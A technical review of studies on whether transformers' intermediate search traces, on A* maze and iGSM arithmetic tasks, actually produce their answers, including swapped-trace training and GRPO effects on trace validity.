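The results vary with the kind of maze. Each cell in the table below gives plan accuracy, then trace validity among the correct plans, both as percentages. The first column of results comes from an earlier run in which the Wilson model was trained on only 50,000 mazes. The last comes from Qwen3-8B, the pretrained language model that Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* steps written as English sentences.

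| Test mazes | Loops? | Wilson model, 50,000 mazes | Searchformer-style model, 500,000 mazes | Qwen3-8B, 50,000 Wilson mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | No | 50.1 / 95.2 | 40.8 / 89.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Kruskal | No | 49.7 / 96.2 | 44.6 / 93.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 |
| DFS | No | 30.8 / 82.1 | 19.9 / 85.4 | 99.3 / 100.0 |
| Drunkard's walk | Yes | 2.5 / 4.0 | 62.1 / 85.2 | 53.4 / 33.7 |
| Searchformer-style | Yes | 0.0 / none correct | 56.2 / 81.1 | 6.0 / 6.6 |

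Loops in a maze seem to hurt performance more than an unfamiliar maze type does. The small model trained on Wilson mazes had never seen Kruskal mazes, yet it did as well on them as on Wilson mazes. Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace before every correct plan on all three tree-like types, two of which it had not trained on. Both models did very poorly on open mazes, which have loops. The model trained on open mazes could solve some tree-like ones, and its traces were valid more often on those than on open mazes.

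We would expect this pattern if training on Wilson mazes taught a search procedure that lacked the rule for cells already reached. It isn't proof, because open mazes also differ in other ways, such as the number and position of the walls listed in the problem description. A cleaner test would add a few loops to Wilson mazes and check whether the first errors appear where a corridor rejoins one already explored.

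Qwen3-8B's results on drunkard's-walk mazes are the best support for Valmeekam and colleagues' claim. The model solved over half of the mazes, but two thirds of its correct plans came after an invalid trace. A plausible explanation is that it wrote a broken search and then found the route from the maze description anyway. The version fine-tuned on answers alone solved 61.5 percent of the same mazes, so the network could often find a route without a trace.

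Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, report "only a loose correlation" between trace validity and plan correctness, especially outside the training distribution. The mismatch is mostly outside that distribution. On mazes like those in training, validity and correctness nearly coincide for the Wilson model and agree fairly well for the Searchformer-style model. On all four unfamiliar maze types, 85 to 93 percent of the Searchformer-style model's correct plans still have valid traces. Validity and correctness no longer match when models trained on tree-like mazes are tested on mazes with loops.

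A close match rules out the possibility that these models write arbitrary tokens and then happen to produce a good route, but it doesn't show that the trace produced the route.

### Longer problems, another seed and the original Searchformer models

Valmeekam and colleagues also found that as problems got longer, accuracy fell from 67.8 to 16.2 percent, and the share of correct plans with valid traces fell from 87.9 to 51.8 percent. At first sight, the model seems to rely less on valid traces as problems get harder.

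Multiplying the percentages gives each outcome's share of all problems. The share with a valid trace and a correct plan fell from 59.6 to 8.4 percent, while the share with an invalid trace and a correct plan barely changed, from 8.2 to 7.8 percent. The model lost most of its ability to write valid searches, and the fall in correct plans with valid traces accounts for nearly all the lost accuracy. It didn't get better at finding routes without a valid search. This is what one would expect if most correct plans depended on the search, but a common cause, such as errors accumulating over long outputs, would also produce it.

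The researchers then trained the Searchformer-style model again from a different random starting point, or seed. Accuracy was similar or a little higher on most types of maze, but the validity figures look much worse:

| Test mazes | First seed | Second seed, as printed | Second seed, validity divided by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 40.8 / 89.0 | 43.3 / 42.6 | 98.4 |
| Kruskal | 44.6 / 93.0 | 44.3 / 43.6 | 98.4 |
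| DFS | 19.9 / 85.4 | 20.6 / 18.7 | 90.8 |
| Drunkard's walk | 62.1 / 85.2 | 66.3 / 62.3 | 94.0 |
| Searchformer-style | 56.2 / 81.1 | 64.9 / 58.9 | 90.8 |

The caption describes all the validity figures as percentages of the correct plans, but the second run's figures are probably percentages of all responses. Each is just below the accuracy beside it on five test sets whose accuracies range from 20.6 to 66.3 percent, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence. The last column would then give the values comparable to the first run's. If the caption is right, changing the seed halved trace validity on Wilson mazes with almost no effect on accuracy, which would be striking evidence that the two are only loosely connected. On the more likely reading, the second model's traces were valid even more often than the first's.

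Valmeekam and colleagues also ran their checker on models of 15 to 175 million parameters that Lehnert and colleagues had trained. For each model size, they checked five runs of 6,400 responses. At every size, a considerable number of correct plans followed invalid traces. Fewer than 1 percent of the training examples contained faulty traces, which is probably too few to explain this result.

This result is compatible with the earlier finding that trace-trained models reproduced A*'s entire output on more than 90 percent of test mazes, because a model can follow A* exactly under good conditions and make frequent mistakes under others. The two seem to clash because at most one maze in ten in the earlier tests could have had a correct plan after an invalid trace. But the 90 percent figure comes from data with fixed tie-breaks, and accuracy varied greatly with maze size and the amount of training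 data.

### Legal searches followed by a different plan

The mismatch row in the error table comes closest to testing whether the model reads its plan off its trace. Combining it with the row for responses without errors gives the share of rule-abiding traces followed by a different plan. For the Wilson model, this is

8.24 / (42.60 + 8.24) = 16.2 percent

or about one in six. The same sum for the Searchformer-style model gives 14.5 percent. These are calculations from the error table, not results that Valmeekam and colleagues report.

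The paper's confusion matrices, which sort responses by whether the plan was correct and whether the trace was valid, can be used to check the error table. Multiplying plan accuracy by trace validity gives the share of responses with both right. For the Searchformer-style model, this share averages 38.7 percent over the five test sets, about one point below the 39.72 percent with no error. For the Wilson model, it is 78.1 percent on its own mazes. For the average over all five types to be 42.60 percent, the other four must average about 34 percent, which is plausible for a model that handles tree-like mazes and fails on open ones. The two sets of figures are consistent enough to keep the one-in-six estimate, but it averages over very different mazes and may not hold for any one type.

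A tree-like maze has only one route to the goal, so a plan that departs from the route found by a legal search must be wrong, unless it merely doubles back on itself. In such a maze, then, the model can search for hundreds of steps, reach the goal and still give the wrong answer. A conventional program would hardly ever do this, because recovering the route is easy once A* has closed the goal.

This is harder for a transformer. The trace doesn't name each cell's parent, so the network has to find the line that created the cell and then the last "close" line before it. The links from cell to parent also run from the goal back to the start, while the model has to write the plan from the start. At the first fork in the route, it must already have computed which branch leads to the goal, and that may require following a hundred links before it has written any of the plan.

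A mismatch can therefore arise in two ways. The model may work out the plan from the maze without using the trace, or it may take the route from the trace and make errors in doing so. A single wrong cell near the end of a long plan also counts the same as an entirely different route. Comparing the faulty plans with the searches before them would help distinguish the two causes. The model is probably misreading the trace if most of these plans follow the search's route except at a fork or two, and probably doing something else if they have little in common with it.

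### Trace length and difficulty

People often treat the length of a reasoning trace as a measure of effort and assume that a model writes more when a problem is harder. Palod and colleagues tested this on mazes, defining difficulty as the number of operations A* needs. A* prints one line per operation, so the length of its trace measures the difficulty. Their model had the same design and amount of training as the Wilson model, and it solved 80 percent of new Wilson mazes.

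Valmeekam and colleagues report that on familiar mazes, the length of the model's trace and the length of A*'s trace had a rank correlation of 0.98. A rank correlation of 1 means that sorting the mazes by either length gives the same order, and 0 means that the two orders show no consistent relationship. On unfamiliar mazes, the correlation was 0.02, which could easily be chance (p = 0.55).

Palod and colleagues then tested the model on 100 grids that were empty except for a border of walls four cells thick. The model solved five. On some of the easiest, where the start and goal were close together, it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. In one example, with the start at (18, 11) and the goal at (15, 12), A* finds a four-move route in only 25 lines, or 125 tokens.

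Problems on an empty grid are usually easy for A* by the study's own measure, but not always. With no walls in the way, every cell in the rectangle between start and goal has the same f, and with the tie-breaks in the example, A* closes all the others before it closes the goal. The rectangle in the example has eight cells. It has about 70 on average when the start and goal are placed at random in the 22 by 22 interior, and 484 when they are in opposite corners.

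They are also about as unlike the Wilson mazes as possible, because every two-by-two block of free cells is a loop. A model that had learned to create every neighbour except the parent would keep returning to cells it had already reached, and its trace could go on indefinitely. This is a guess, but it would explain both the long traces and the failure to finish. Counting the repeated "create" lines would test it.

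Both studies conclude that trace length is largely unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. This holds for these models on unfamiliar mazes, so you can't tell from length alone whether a very long trace comes from a large search or from a model that has stopped following the algorithm.

However, the result on unfamiliar mazes adds little to the finding about validity. A valid trace is about as long as A*'s because it records much the same search. Once the model stops writing valid searches, there is no particular reason to expect the lengths to match. The model also hardly ever succeeds on the mazes where the correlation is near zero, so the figure mostly describes failed attempts and doesn't show how much the model needs to write when it succeeds.

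On new Wilson mazes, the model adjusted its amount of computation to the problem. It wrote more tokens, and so made more passes through the network, almost exactly when A* needed more steps. Palod and colleagues attribute this to "approximate recall" of the training distribution. The model can't have been recalling whole traces, since the test mazes were new and each needed its own sequence of coordinates. The description fits if recall means a procedure that works only on mazes of a familiar kind, but such a procedure still adjusts the amount of computation to the maze.

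They go further and say that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data. Their experiments show that the link between length and difficulty disappears on some unfamiliar mazes, but they don't measure distance from the training data or show that traces get longer as it increases. The small Wilson model solved nearly as many Kruskal mazes as Wilson mazes, with valid traces just as often, even though the Kruskal mazes come from a different generator. This suggests that any measure of distance would have to account for the structure of the mazes.

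## Training on traces from the wrong maze

On familiar mazes, a model trained on correct A\* traces usually writes a valid search before a correct plan. The plan may depend on that search, or the model may work out each separately from the maze description. To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues trained new models on data in which each search trace came from a different maze.

They shuffled the traces among their 500,000 Wilson mazes at random but left each maze with its correct plan. They did the same with their 500,000 Searchformer-style mazes. The nine-cell maze from earlier has its start at 0 2, its goal at 1 0 and the plan 0 2, 0 1, 0 0, 1 0. After the shuffle, its training example would still contain that start, goal and plan, but the trace before the plan might begin with `create 2 2 c0 c2` and record a search for a different goal among different walls.

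The swapped dataset contains the same half a million traces as the original, with the same vocabulary, format and range of lengths. A network can still learn from them that a search moves between adjacent cells and that g goes up by one with each step. It can't learn anything that connects the trace to the maze. Because the pairing is random, the training data obey

P(trace | maze) = P(trace)

P(plan | maze, trace) = P(plan | maze)

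The first equation implies that the model predicts a swapped trace best by ignoring the maze it is given, so it learns to write a plausible search of an imaginary maze. The second implies that the trace doesn't help predict the plan, so the model has to work out the plan from the maze description.

### Accuracy with correct, swapped and no traces

All the models had the same architecture. The table gives plan accuracy, as a percentage, on 1,000 new mazes of each kind.

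| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

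Neither swapped model produced a valid trace. In about 60 percent of their outputs, the first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list, and in about a third it was entering a wall.

On the three tree-like kinds of maze, the Wilson-trained models did about equally well with correct and swapped traces, and both did far better than the solution-only model. On Wilson mazes, the swapped model's 3.4-point lead over the correct-trace model could be chance. It beat the solution-only model by more than seventy points. The content of the swapped traces can't explain that gain, because they contain no information about the maze being solved.

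The swap also removes any link between the length of a trace and the difficulty of the maze it is paired with. A model trained on correct Wilson traces writes longer traces when A\* needs more steps. Swapped traces don't teach this pattern, yet the model trained on them did just as well. The gain on these mazes therefore doesn't require the model to adjust its amount of computation to the problem.

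When both models were trained on Searchformer-style mazes, the swapped model did better than the correct-trace model on all five kinds of maze. Its lead was about 33 points on the Searchformer-style mazes (89.1 to 56.2 percent) and also on unfamiliar drunkard's-walk mazes (95.4 to 62.1 percent), the result Valmeekam and colleagues stress. Unfamiliarity therefore can't be the main cause of the gap. Both of these kinds of maze have loops. On the three kinds without loops, the swapped model's lead was between 5 and 9 points.

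The experiment does not include a solution-only model for Searchformer-style training. So on the mazes where the swap looks most impressive, it compares two kinds of trace but does not show whether either is better than no trace.

### Repeat runs

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the Searchformer-style experiment with a second random initialization. They also trained a model from the first initialization on a new random pairing of mazes and traces.

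| Repeat run | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces, second seed | 43.3 | 44.3 | 20.6 | 66.3 | 64.9 |
| Swapped traces, second seed | 48.5 | 54.9 | 30.7 | 87.8 | 86.8 |
| Swapped traces, new pairing | 42.8 | 49.6 | 28.8 | 92.5 | 86.4 |

The swapped models still led on open mazes with the second seed, by about 22 points instead of about 33. Their lead on tree-like mazes was again much smaller, and on Wilson mazes the model with the new pairing scored slightly below the second correct-trace model.

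The repeat runs don't include the Wilson-trained models or the solution-only baseline. Changing the seed moved the correct-trace model's accuracy on the kind of maze it was trained on by 8.7 points, from 56.2 to 64.9 percent. Differences of a few points between single runs, such as those between the correct and swapped Wilson models, therefore mean little, but a difference of seventy points is much larger than this variation.

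### Mixing correct and swapped traces

In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces in a set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. They report that plan accuracy follows a U-shaped curve, falling when a small share of the traces come from the wrong maze, then rising as the share grows, until the fully swapped model matches or beats the one trained on correct traces. They conclude that traces help because they are consistent, whether or not their content is correct. Kambhampati and colleagues, a group that includes most of the same researchers, suggest more cautiously that what matters is "perhaps a consistent pattern in the training data".

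The models with a quarter, a half and three quarters of their traces swapped solved 64.7, 61.8 and 60.0 percent of new Wilson mazes. These scores differ by less than five points, and changing the seed can produce a larger difference, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. An earlier run on 50,000 Wilson mazes with only correct traces solved 50.1 percent, fewer than any of the mixed models. If swapping a few traces lowers accuracy, that run can't be the starting point of the curve, and the two sets of runs must have differed in some other way, such as the length of training.

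Trace validity changed much more than accuracy. Multiplying the published percentages gives the share of all mazes that each model solved after a valid trace and after an invalid one:

| Share of traces swapped | Solved after a valid trace | Solved after an invalid trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 54.9 | 9.8 | 64.7 |
| A half | 50.2 | 11.6 | 61.8 |
| Three quarters | 18.2 | 41.8 | 60.0 |

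As the share of traces from the wrong maze rose from a half to three quarters, the models went from solving mazes mostly after a valid search to solving them mostly without one. This suggests a more specific reason for a dip. The easiest way to predict the plan is to take it from the trace if the trace comes from the right maze, but otherwise the network has to work out the route from the maze description. A mixed dataset teaches both methods but gives fewer examples of each, and 50,000 mazes is not a large training set.

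Both accounts predict that accuracy is lowest at some intermediate mixture, but they differ on how much more data would help. If accuracy drops because each method gets too few examples, the dip should shrink or disappear with 500,000 mazes. If inconsistency itself lowers accuracy, more data with the same mixture should help less.

*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) supports a broader version of the consistency idea. It compares models trained on efficient and inefficient traces of searches for the shortest route through a layered graph. With the same number of training tokens, the models trained on inefficient traces generalised better, even though their traces were longer and they therefore saw fewer graphs. The study also measured how confidently each model predicted the next token of its traces, since an orderly trace may be easier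 to learn than a brief one. But every trace came from the right graph, so the result doesn't explain how a trace from the wrong maze can help.

### Rival explanations

Training on swapped traces works far better than training without traces on tree-like mazes, and far better than training on correct traces on open mazes. These two gaps may have different causes.

One possible cause of the first gap is extra computation. While the network prints a trace, it can use the extra passes to work on the maze description, whatever the tokens are, and then use the results when it writes the plan. Some language models benefit from meaningless text. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler before the answer raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of mathematics problems from 45 to 51 percent. If extra computation causes the gap in the mazes, a long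 row of dots should work about as well as a swapped trace.

The explanation can also be tested without new training. The length of a swapped model's trace should be unrelated to the maze, so variation in length provides a natural experiment. If the explanation is right, then among equally difficult mazes, the model should succeed more often when it happens to write a longer trace.

The traces may instead help during training. Lehnert and colleagues report that their solution-only models wrote sequences about a tenth as long as their trace-trained models did, so over the same number of training steps, a solution-only model gets feedback on far fewer tokens. Even a trace from the wrong maze gives a network practice with coordinates, neighbouring cells and tracking a position on a grid, all of which it needs to write a route. If so, dots should help very little, since there is nothing to learn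 from them, and most of the gain should remain when the trained model writes the plan without a trace.

Dualformer kept much of its gain when it didn't write traces. Kambhampati and colleagues cite it as evidence that wrong traces can improve performance, because Su and colleagues had deleted parts of its training traces. But the remaining parts still listed cells A\* had reached in the right maze, so Dualformer's results don't show whether training on traces from other mazes would also help a model that doesn't write traces.

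The solution-only baseline may also be unusually weak. It solved only 10.0 percent of Wilson mazes. A network that Nolte and colleagues trained with a different objective solved most mazes of this size without writing a trace. On 10 by 10 mazes, their next-token models learned the training mazes quickly but solved fewer than half of the new ones. With the other objective, 25,000 training mazes were enough to solve every new one.

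Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, report results for networks that produce no intermediate tokens and instead apply the same few layers repeatedly to their internal state. Small networks of this kind have done very well at finding shortest paths through mazes. Their success fits both the extra-computation explanation and the weak-baseline one, because they do a lot of computation before answering and are also trained differently from a next-token model.

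A stronger baseline would narrow the first gap and undercut any claim that a transformer needs intermediate tokens to solve mazes, but it wouldn't explain why a useless trace helps the weak model. Swapping the trace leaves the plan unchanged, so the model can still take the shortcut that Bachmann and Nagarajan described, in which it learns to continue a correct route without learning to choose one. If that shortcut holds back the solution-only model, the extra passes or the extra training signal must be helping the swapped model get past it.

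Part of the second gap could arise because the swapped model learns to ignore its trace. Swapped training encourages this, since any information the model takes from the trace will be misleading. But this can't explain the first gap, because a model that made no use of the trace, in training or when answering, would do no better than the solution-only model. The swapped model must therefore gain something from the tokens, even if it ignores what they describe.

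Correct traces, by contrast, teach the network to rely on the search, which hurts its answers when the search goes wrong. The results on open mazes fit this account, because A\* has to keep track of cells it has already reached in those mazes, and the correct-trace model often loses track of its open list. The correct-trace model solves only 56.2 percent of Searchformer-style mazes. Lack of capacity doesn't explain this result, since a network of the same size can solve 89.1 percent after a useless trace. On Wilson mazes, the correct-trace model usually writes a valid search, so ignoring the search would help little, and the two models score about the same.

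The error counts are consistent with this. Across all five kinds of maze, the Wilson model trained on correct traces produced a malformed line in 35.8 percent of its outputs, compared with 10.1 percent for the swapped model. For the Searchformer-style models, the figures were 31.1 and 4.5 percent. A search of an imaginary maze is easier to write without errors because it only has to be internally consistent. Some of the correct-trace models' failures may therefore occur because the trace is hard to produce. For example, Palod and colleagues found that on empty grids the Wilson-trained model sometimes kept writing until it reached its token limit.

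Reliance on a broken search still can't explain most of the Wilson-trained models' failures on open mazes. Swapped training should remove that reliance, yet the swapped Wilson model solved only 11.7 percent of drunkard's-walk mazes, up from none, and 0.2 percent of Searchformer-style ones. Whatever method it learned for finding routes in tree-like mazes hardly works on open ones either.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

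The swap changes the trace's content but not its length or style. Researchers would have to change length and style separately to find out which one helps.

| Control | What it would show | In the maze swap study? |
|---|---|---|
| Train with a row of dots as long as each trace | If accuracy stays near 83 percent on Wilson mazes, extra passes are enough. If it falls towards 10 percent, the network needs search-like text | No |
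| Put another maze's trace before the plan at test time | If the plan changes or fails, the model was using the content of its trace | No |
| Delete the trace at test time | If accuracy stays high, the benefit came from training. If it collapses, the model may need the extra passes | No; Dualformer's plan-only mode is the closest match |
| Train a stronger solution-only model | How much of the first gap comes from a weak baseline | No; other maze studies used different objectives or architectures |
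| Train a solution-only model on Searchformer-style mazes | Whether any trace helps on open mazes | No |

The filler control is the most informative for the first gap, because the two main explanations predict nearly opposite results. The rows of dots would need to be as long as the original traces, since a short row would test only whether a little extra computation helps. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tried a partial version of this matching on arithmetic word problems. They matched each swapped trace to its problem's number of operations, which made almost no difference. They also trained a model with no traces on the same problems.

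Replacing the trace at test time would help with the second gap. A model trained on correct traces could be given a valid trace, a trace from another maze, or a valid trace with one branch changed. If the model follows the altered trace into a wall, it is relying on the trace's content. A model trained on swapped traces should produce the same plan whichever trace it is given. This test needs only the existing models, so it would take much less compute than another training run.

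The results of deleting the trace are harder to interpret. The swapped model has never written a plan directly after a maze description, so it might fail only because the request is unfamiliar. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting the whole trace from 5 percent of Dualformer's maze training examples. Adding a similar share of solutions without traces to the swapped training set would make the comparison fair, although it would also train the model a little to answer without a trace.

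### Rewarding correct plans

Valmeekam and colleagues next trained the models further with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method that Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is widely used for outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers and ignores the content of the trace. The model writes a group of outputs for each problem, in this case 16, and a program gives each output a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then compares each output with its group:

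advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 plans are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct outputs more likely and every token in the incorrect ones less likely, including the trace tokens. If all 16 plans are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and training favors none of the outputs.

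The researchers used 10,000 new mazes of the kind each model had trained on. The table shows results on that kind of maze before GRPO and after 140 steps. It includes the three partly swapped models, which had started from the smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes.

| Model | Plan accuracy (%) | Valid traces among correct plans (%) | Correct plans among outputs that failed the trace check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
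| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 → 89.6 | 97.1 → 98.2 | 10 → 13 |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 56.2 → 89.1 | 81.1 → 43.4 | 20 → 82 |
| Wilson, a quarter swapped | 64.7 → 82.5 | 84.9 → 91.9 | 22 → 28 |
| Wilson, half swapped | 61.8 → 87.9 | 81.2 → 73.6 | 23 → 66 |
| Wilson, three quarters swapped | 60.0 → 91.2 | 30.3 → 13.2 | 51 → 90 |
| Wilson, all swapped | 83.3 → 99.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 83 → over 99 |

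The last column is a calculation from the two before it. It uses the fact that a trace can pass the whole check only if the plan matches the route the search found, which makes the plan correct. With accuracy a and validity v written as fractions, the figure is

a(1 − v) / (1 − av)

GRPO improved every model's plans on its own kind of maze, but its effect on the traces varied widely. The Wilson model trained on correct traces kept its trace validity near 98 percent. The fully swapped model reached almost perfect plan accuracy on Wilson mazes without producing a single valid trace. Its accuracy on DFS mazes also rose from 52.6 to 81.9 percent, while the correct-trace model's rose from 54.0 to 62.4 percent. Neither model solved more than 0.4 percent of Searchformer-style mazes.

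After 140 steps of GRPO, the Searchformer-style model's accuracy had risen by 33 points, but the share of its correct plans that followed a valid trace had fallen by nearly half. Before GRPO, the model produced a correct plan after a valid trace on 45.6 percent of all mazes, and after an invalid trace on 10.6 percent. Afterward, the figures were 38.7 and 50.4 percent, so the whole gain came from correct plans that followed invalid traces.

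The reward never depends on validity directly, but it can favour valid traces indirectly. If outputs with valid traces are more likely to contain correct plans, they will have higher advantages on average, and training will make such traces more common. The strength of this effect depends on the difference

P(correct plan | valid trace) − P(correct plan | invalid trace)

The first probability is 1 under the full check, so how much a valid trace affects the reward depends only on the second, shown in the last column of the table. When its trace fails, the Wilson model trained on correct traces finds the right plan only about one time in ten, so rewarding correct plans works almost like rewarding valid traces throughout training. For the Searchformer-style model, this rate rises from 20 to 82 percent, so by the end of training a valid trace makes much less difference to the reward.

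The results at 70 steps fit this account. By then, the share of the Searchformer-style model's outputs with both a valid trace and a correct plan had risen from 45.6 to 53.8 percent. It fell to 38.7 percent only in the second half of training, after the model had learned to find many plans without a valid trace. Once most groups contain mostly correct plans, the reward does little to keep traces valid. Long traces may then become invalid, since one wrong line in hundreds is enough. The training settings also include an entropy term, which normally encourages less predictable output and may have contributed to the errors.

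The partly swapped models show the same pattern. With a quarter of the traces swapped, the model still did badly after an invalid trace, and GRPO raised validity. With three quarters swapped, the model already found the right plan half the time after an invalid trace, and GRPO lowered validity to 13.2 percent. In the half-swapped model, the share of all outputs with both a valid trace and a correct plan rose from 50.2 to 64.7 percent. Validity among correct plans still fell from 81.2 to 73.6 percent, because correct plans after invalid traces increased faster.

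GRPO cannot have taught a model trained on swapped traces to write valid searches, because no group contained a valid trace to reinforce. It could still have made the traces useful to the model. Training on swapped traces makes the trace independent of the maze, but a reward on plans would reinforce any pattern of tokens that helped the model find the route, even if the pattern was not a valid A\* trace. Replacing the model's traces before and after GRPO would test this. If the replacement leaves plans correct before GRPO but makes them fail afterwards, the model has begun to use its traces.

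The Searchformer-style model's traces became valid less often, but they probably still follow the maze, at least until their first mistake, because that mistake is rarely entering a wall. The share of outputs whose first error was entering a wall fell from 3.3 to 1.2 percent, whereas for the swapped model it was 34.1 percent before GRPO. The share whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18.0 to 40.2 percent over all five kinds of maze. The Searchformer-style model may have learned to leave out "create" lines, which would make a trace invalid but still leave a usable outline of the search, like the shortened traces in Dualformer's training data. Counting the legal lines in each trace would show whether this happened.

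## The same test on arithmetic word problems

On tree-like mazes, training on traces from the wrong maze worked far better than training without traces. Puduppully and colleagues repeated the swap on arithmetic word problems and found the reverse. On new problems no longer than those in training, a model trained on answers alone solved 87.6 percent, and one trained on swapped traces solved 81.7 percent. A model trained on correct traces solved nearly all (100.0 percent after rounding).

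The problems come from iGSM, a program that generates grade-school math problems and records which quantity depends on which. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced iGSM in *Physics of Language Models* and concluded that small transformers trained on it learn to plan their solutions. Puduppully and colleagues dispute that conclusion as well.

### Manatees, organs and four checks

Each problem uses a hierarchy, such as habitats, animals and organs. Every sentence gives one quantity, either as a number or in terms of other quantities, and the sentences come in random order. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts, and every number lies between 0 and 22.

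In one example, each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the small intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees, and each estuary has 2 walruses. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. The correct trace takes five steps:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | Given | 18 |
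| Manatees per salt marsh | 3 + 18 = 21 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Same as manatees per salt marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

The answer is 14, and the sentence about walruses isn't needed to find it. The problem doesn't state the last two quantities, so the model has to learn from other problems that ilea and salivary glands are organs, and that a marsh's total is the number of manatees times the number of organs in each.

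The difficulty of a problem is the number of operations it needs. Each addition, subtraction, multiplication or copying of a value counts as one operation, so the manatee problem has a difficulty of five.

A program first parses the trace and then makes four checks:

1. Every step uses only quantities that the trace has already defined.
2. Every step uses exactly the inputs that the problem prescribes.
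3. The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the third check. Adding ilea to manatees per marsh instead of to salivary glands would fail the second check, even though the total would be correct because manatees per marsh and salivary glands are both 21.

The program doesn't check how a step combines its inputs. In one case, the model had to multiply the number of each animal in an enclosure by the number of bones that animal has. It multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones per lizard and the number of lizards by the bones per crocodile, and got 22 instead of 20. The trace still passed because the step used the right six quantities.

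### Correct traces on longer problems

Puduppully and colleagues followed Ye and colleagues' recipe to train 124-million-parameter transformers from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. They tested each model on 4,096 new problems at each of several lengths. The table shows the results for the model trained on correct traces. The last column is calculated from their published counts.

| Operations | Correct answers (%) | Correct answer and valid trace (%) | Invalid traces among correct answers (%) | Correct answers among invalid traces (%) |
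|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 0.5 | 41 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 7.5 | 32 |
| 21 | 77.8 | 68.1 | 12.5 | 33 |
| 22 | 67.8 | 53.2 | 21.4 | 34 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 39.7 | 31.6 | 32 |

From 15 to 23 operations, the share of correct answers with an invalid trace rises from 0.5 to 31.6 percent. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid trace as problems get harder. That is right, but the last column shows that an invalid trace is no more likely to precede a correct answer at 23 operations than at 20. The model simply writes many more invalid traces, 58 percent of the total at 23 operations compared with 1 percent at 15. (The 41 percent in the first row comes from only 49 traces.)

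On problems with 23 operations, 750 correct answers followed an invalid trace. In 384 of these (51.2 percent), the trace passed every check that doesn't require looking at the problem. The program failed to parse nearly all the others.

In 377 of the 384 faulty traces, a step used the wrong input. In 234, the mistake didn't change the step's result. For example, one trace added 7 to the number of cells in an owl when the problem called for the number of organs, but both numbers were 0. In another 119, the wrong value didn't affect the answer because a later step multiplied it by zero. Zeros are so common in these problems that always answering 0 would score about 15 percent.

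The equations in these cases are arithmetically correct, and in the published examples they lead to the answer the model gave, so these cases don't suggest that the model found its answer without the trace. Counting only correct answers also selects for harmless mistakes, because a mistake that changed the result would usually have made the answer wrong. The 31.6 percent measures how often a correct answer comes with a faulty derivation, and can't show how often the model ignored what it had written.

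The models also performed well below the originals. At 23 operations, Ye and colleagues report a correct answer with a valid trace on 76.8 percent of problems, compared with 39.7 percent here. Doubling the length of training raised the lower figure only to 41.3 percent. In three runs, between 29 and 32 percent of correct answers had invalid traces, so this share is stable for models of this quality. The original model's share must be lower, because only 23.2 percent of its outputs lacked a correct answer with a valid trace. Even if all of those outputs had correct answers, the share would be 23.2 percent. If a third of them did, as in the table, it would be about 9 percent.

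Ye and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if its steps and final answer were both right, so their accuracy figures couldn't show the gap. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) score similar problems the same way in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. *GSM-Infinite* (2025), which extends the method to larger problems, scores only the final answer, so it can't show the gap either.

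### Whether short solutions show planning

Suppose a problem gives X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. A solver could compute all three quantities, or skip E because Y doesn't depend on it. Ye and colleagues found that their models almost always skipped unneeded quantities like E. On ordinary test problems, the average number of unneeded quantities in a correct solution rounded to 0.00. The researchers inferred that a model works out which quantities it needs before it starts writing.

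They also looked for this information inside the network. They froze the trained model and fitted a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, to predict whether a given quantity was needed. The probe used the numbers from the end of the question, before the model began its solution. It was right 99.8 percent of the time on problems with 15 operations and 94.7 percent on those with 23.

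Puduppully and colleagues object that the training traces were themselves minimal, so the model may only have copied their style. They trained another model on traces that compute every quantity in the problem. Problems with 15 operations contained an average of 2.66 unneeded quantities, and the new model's traces included an average of 2.45 of them. Only 40.2 percent of its traces were minimal, and 37.8 percent of the problems had no unneeded quantities.

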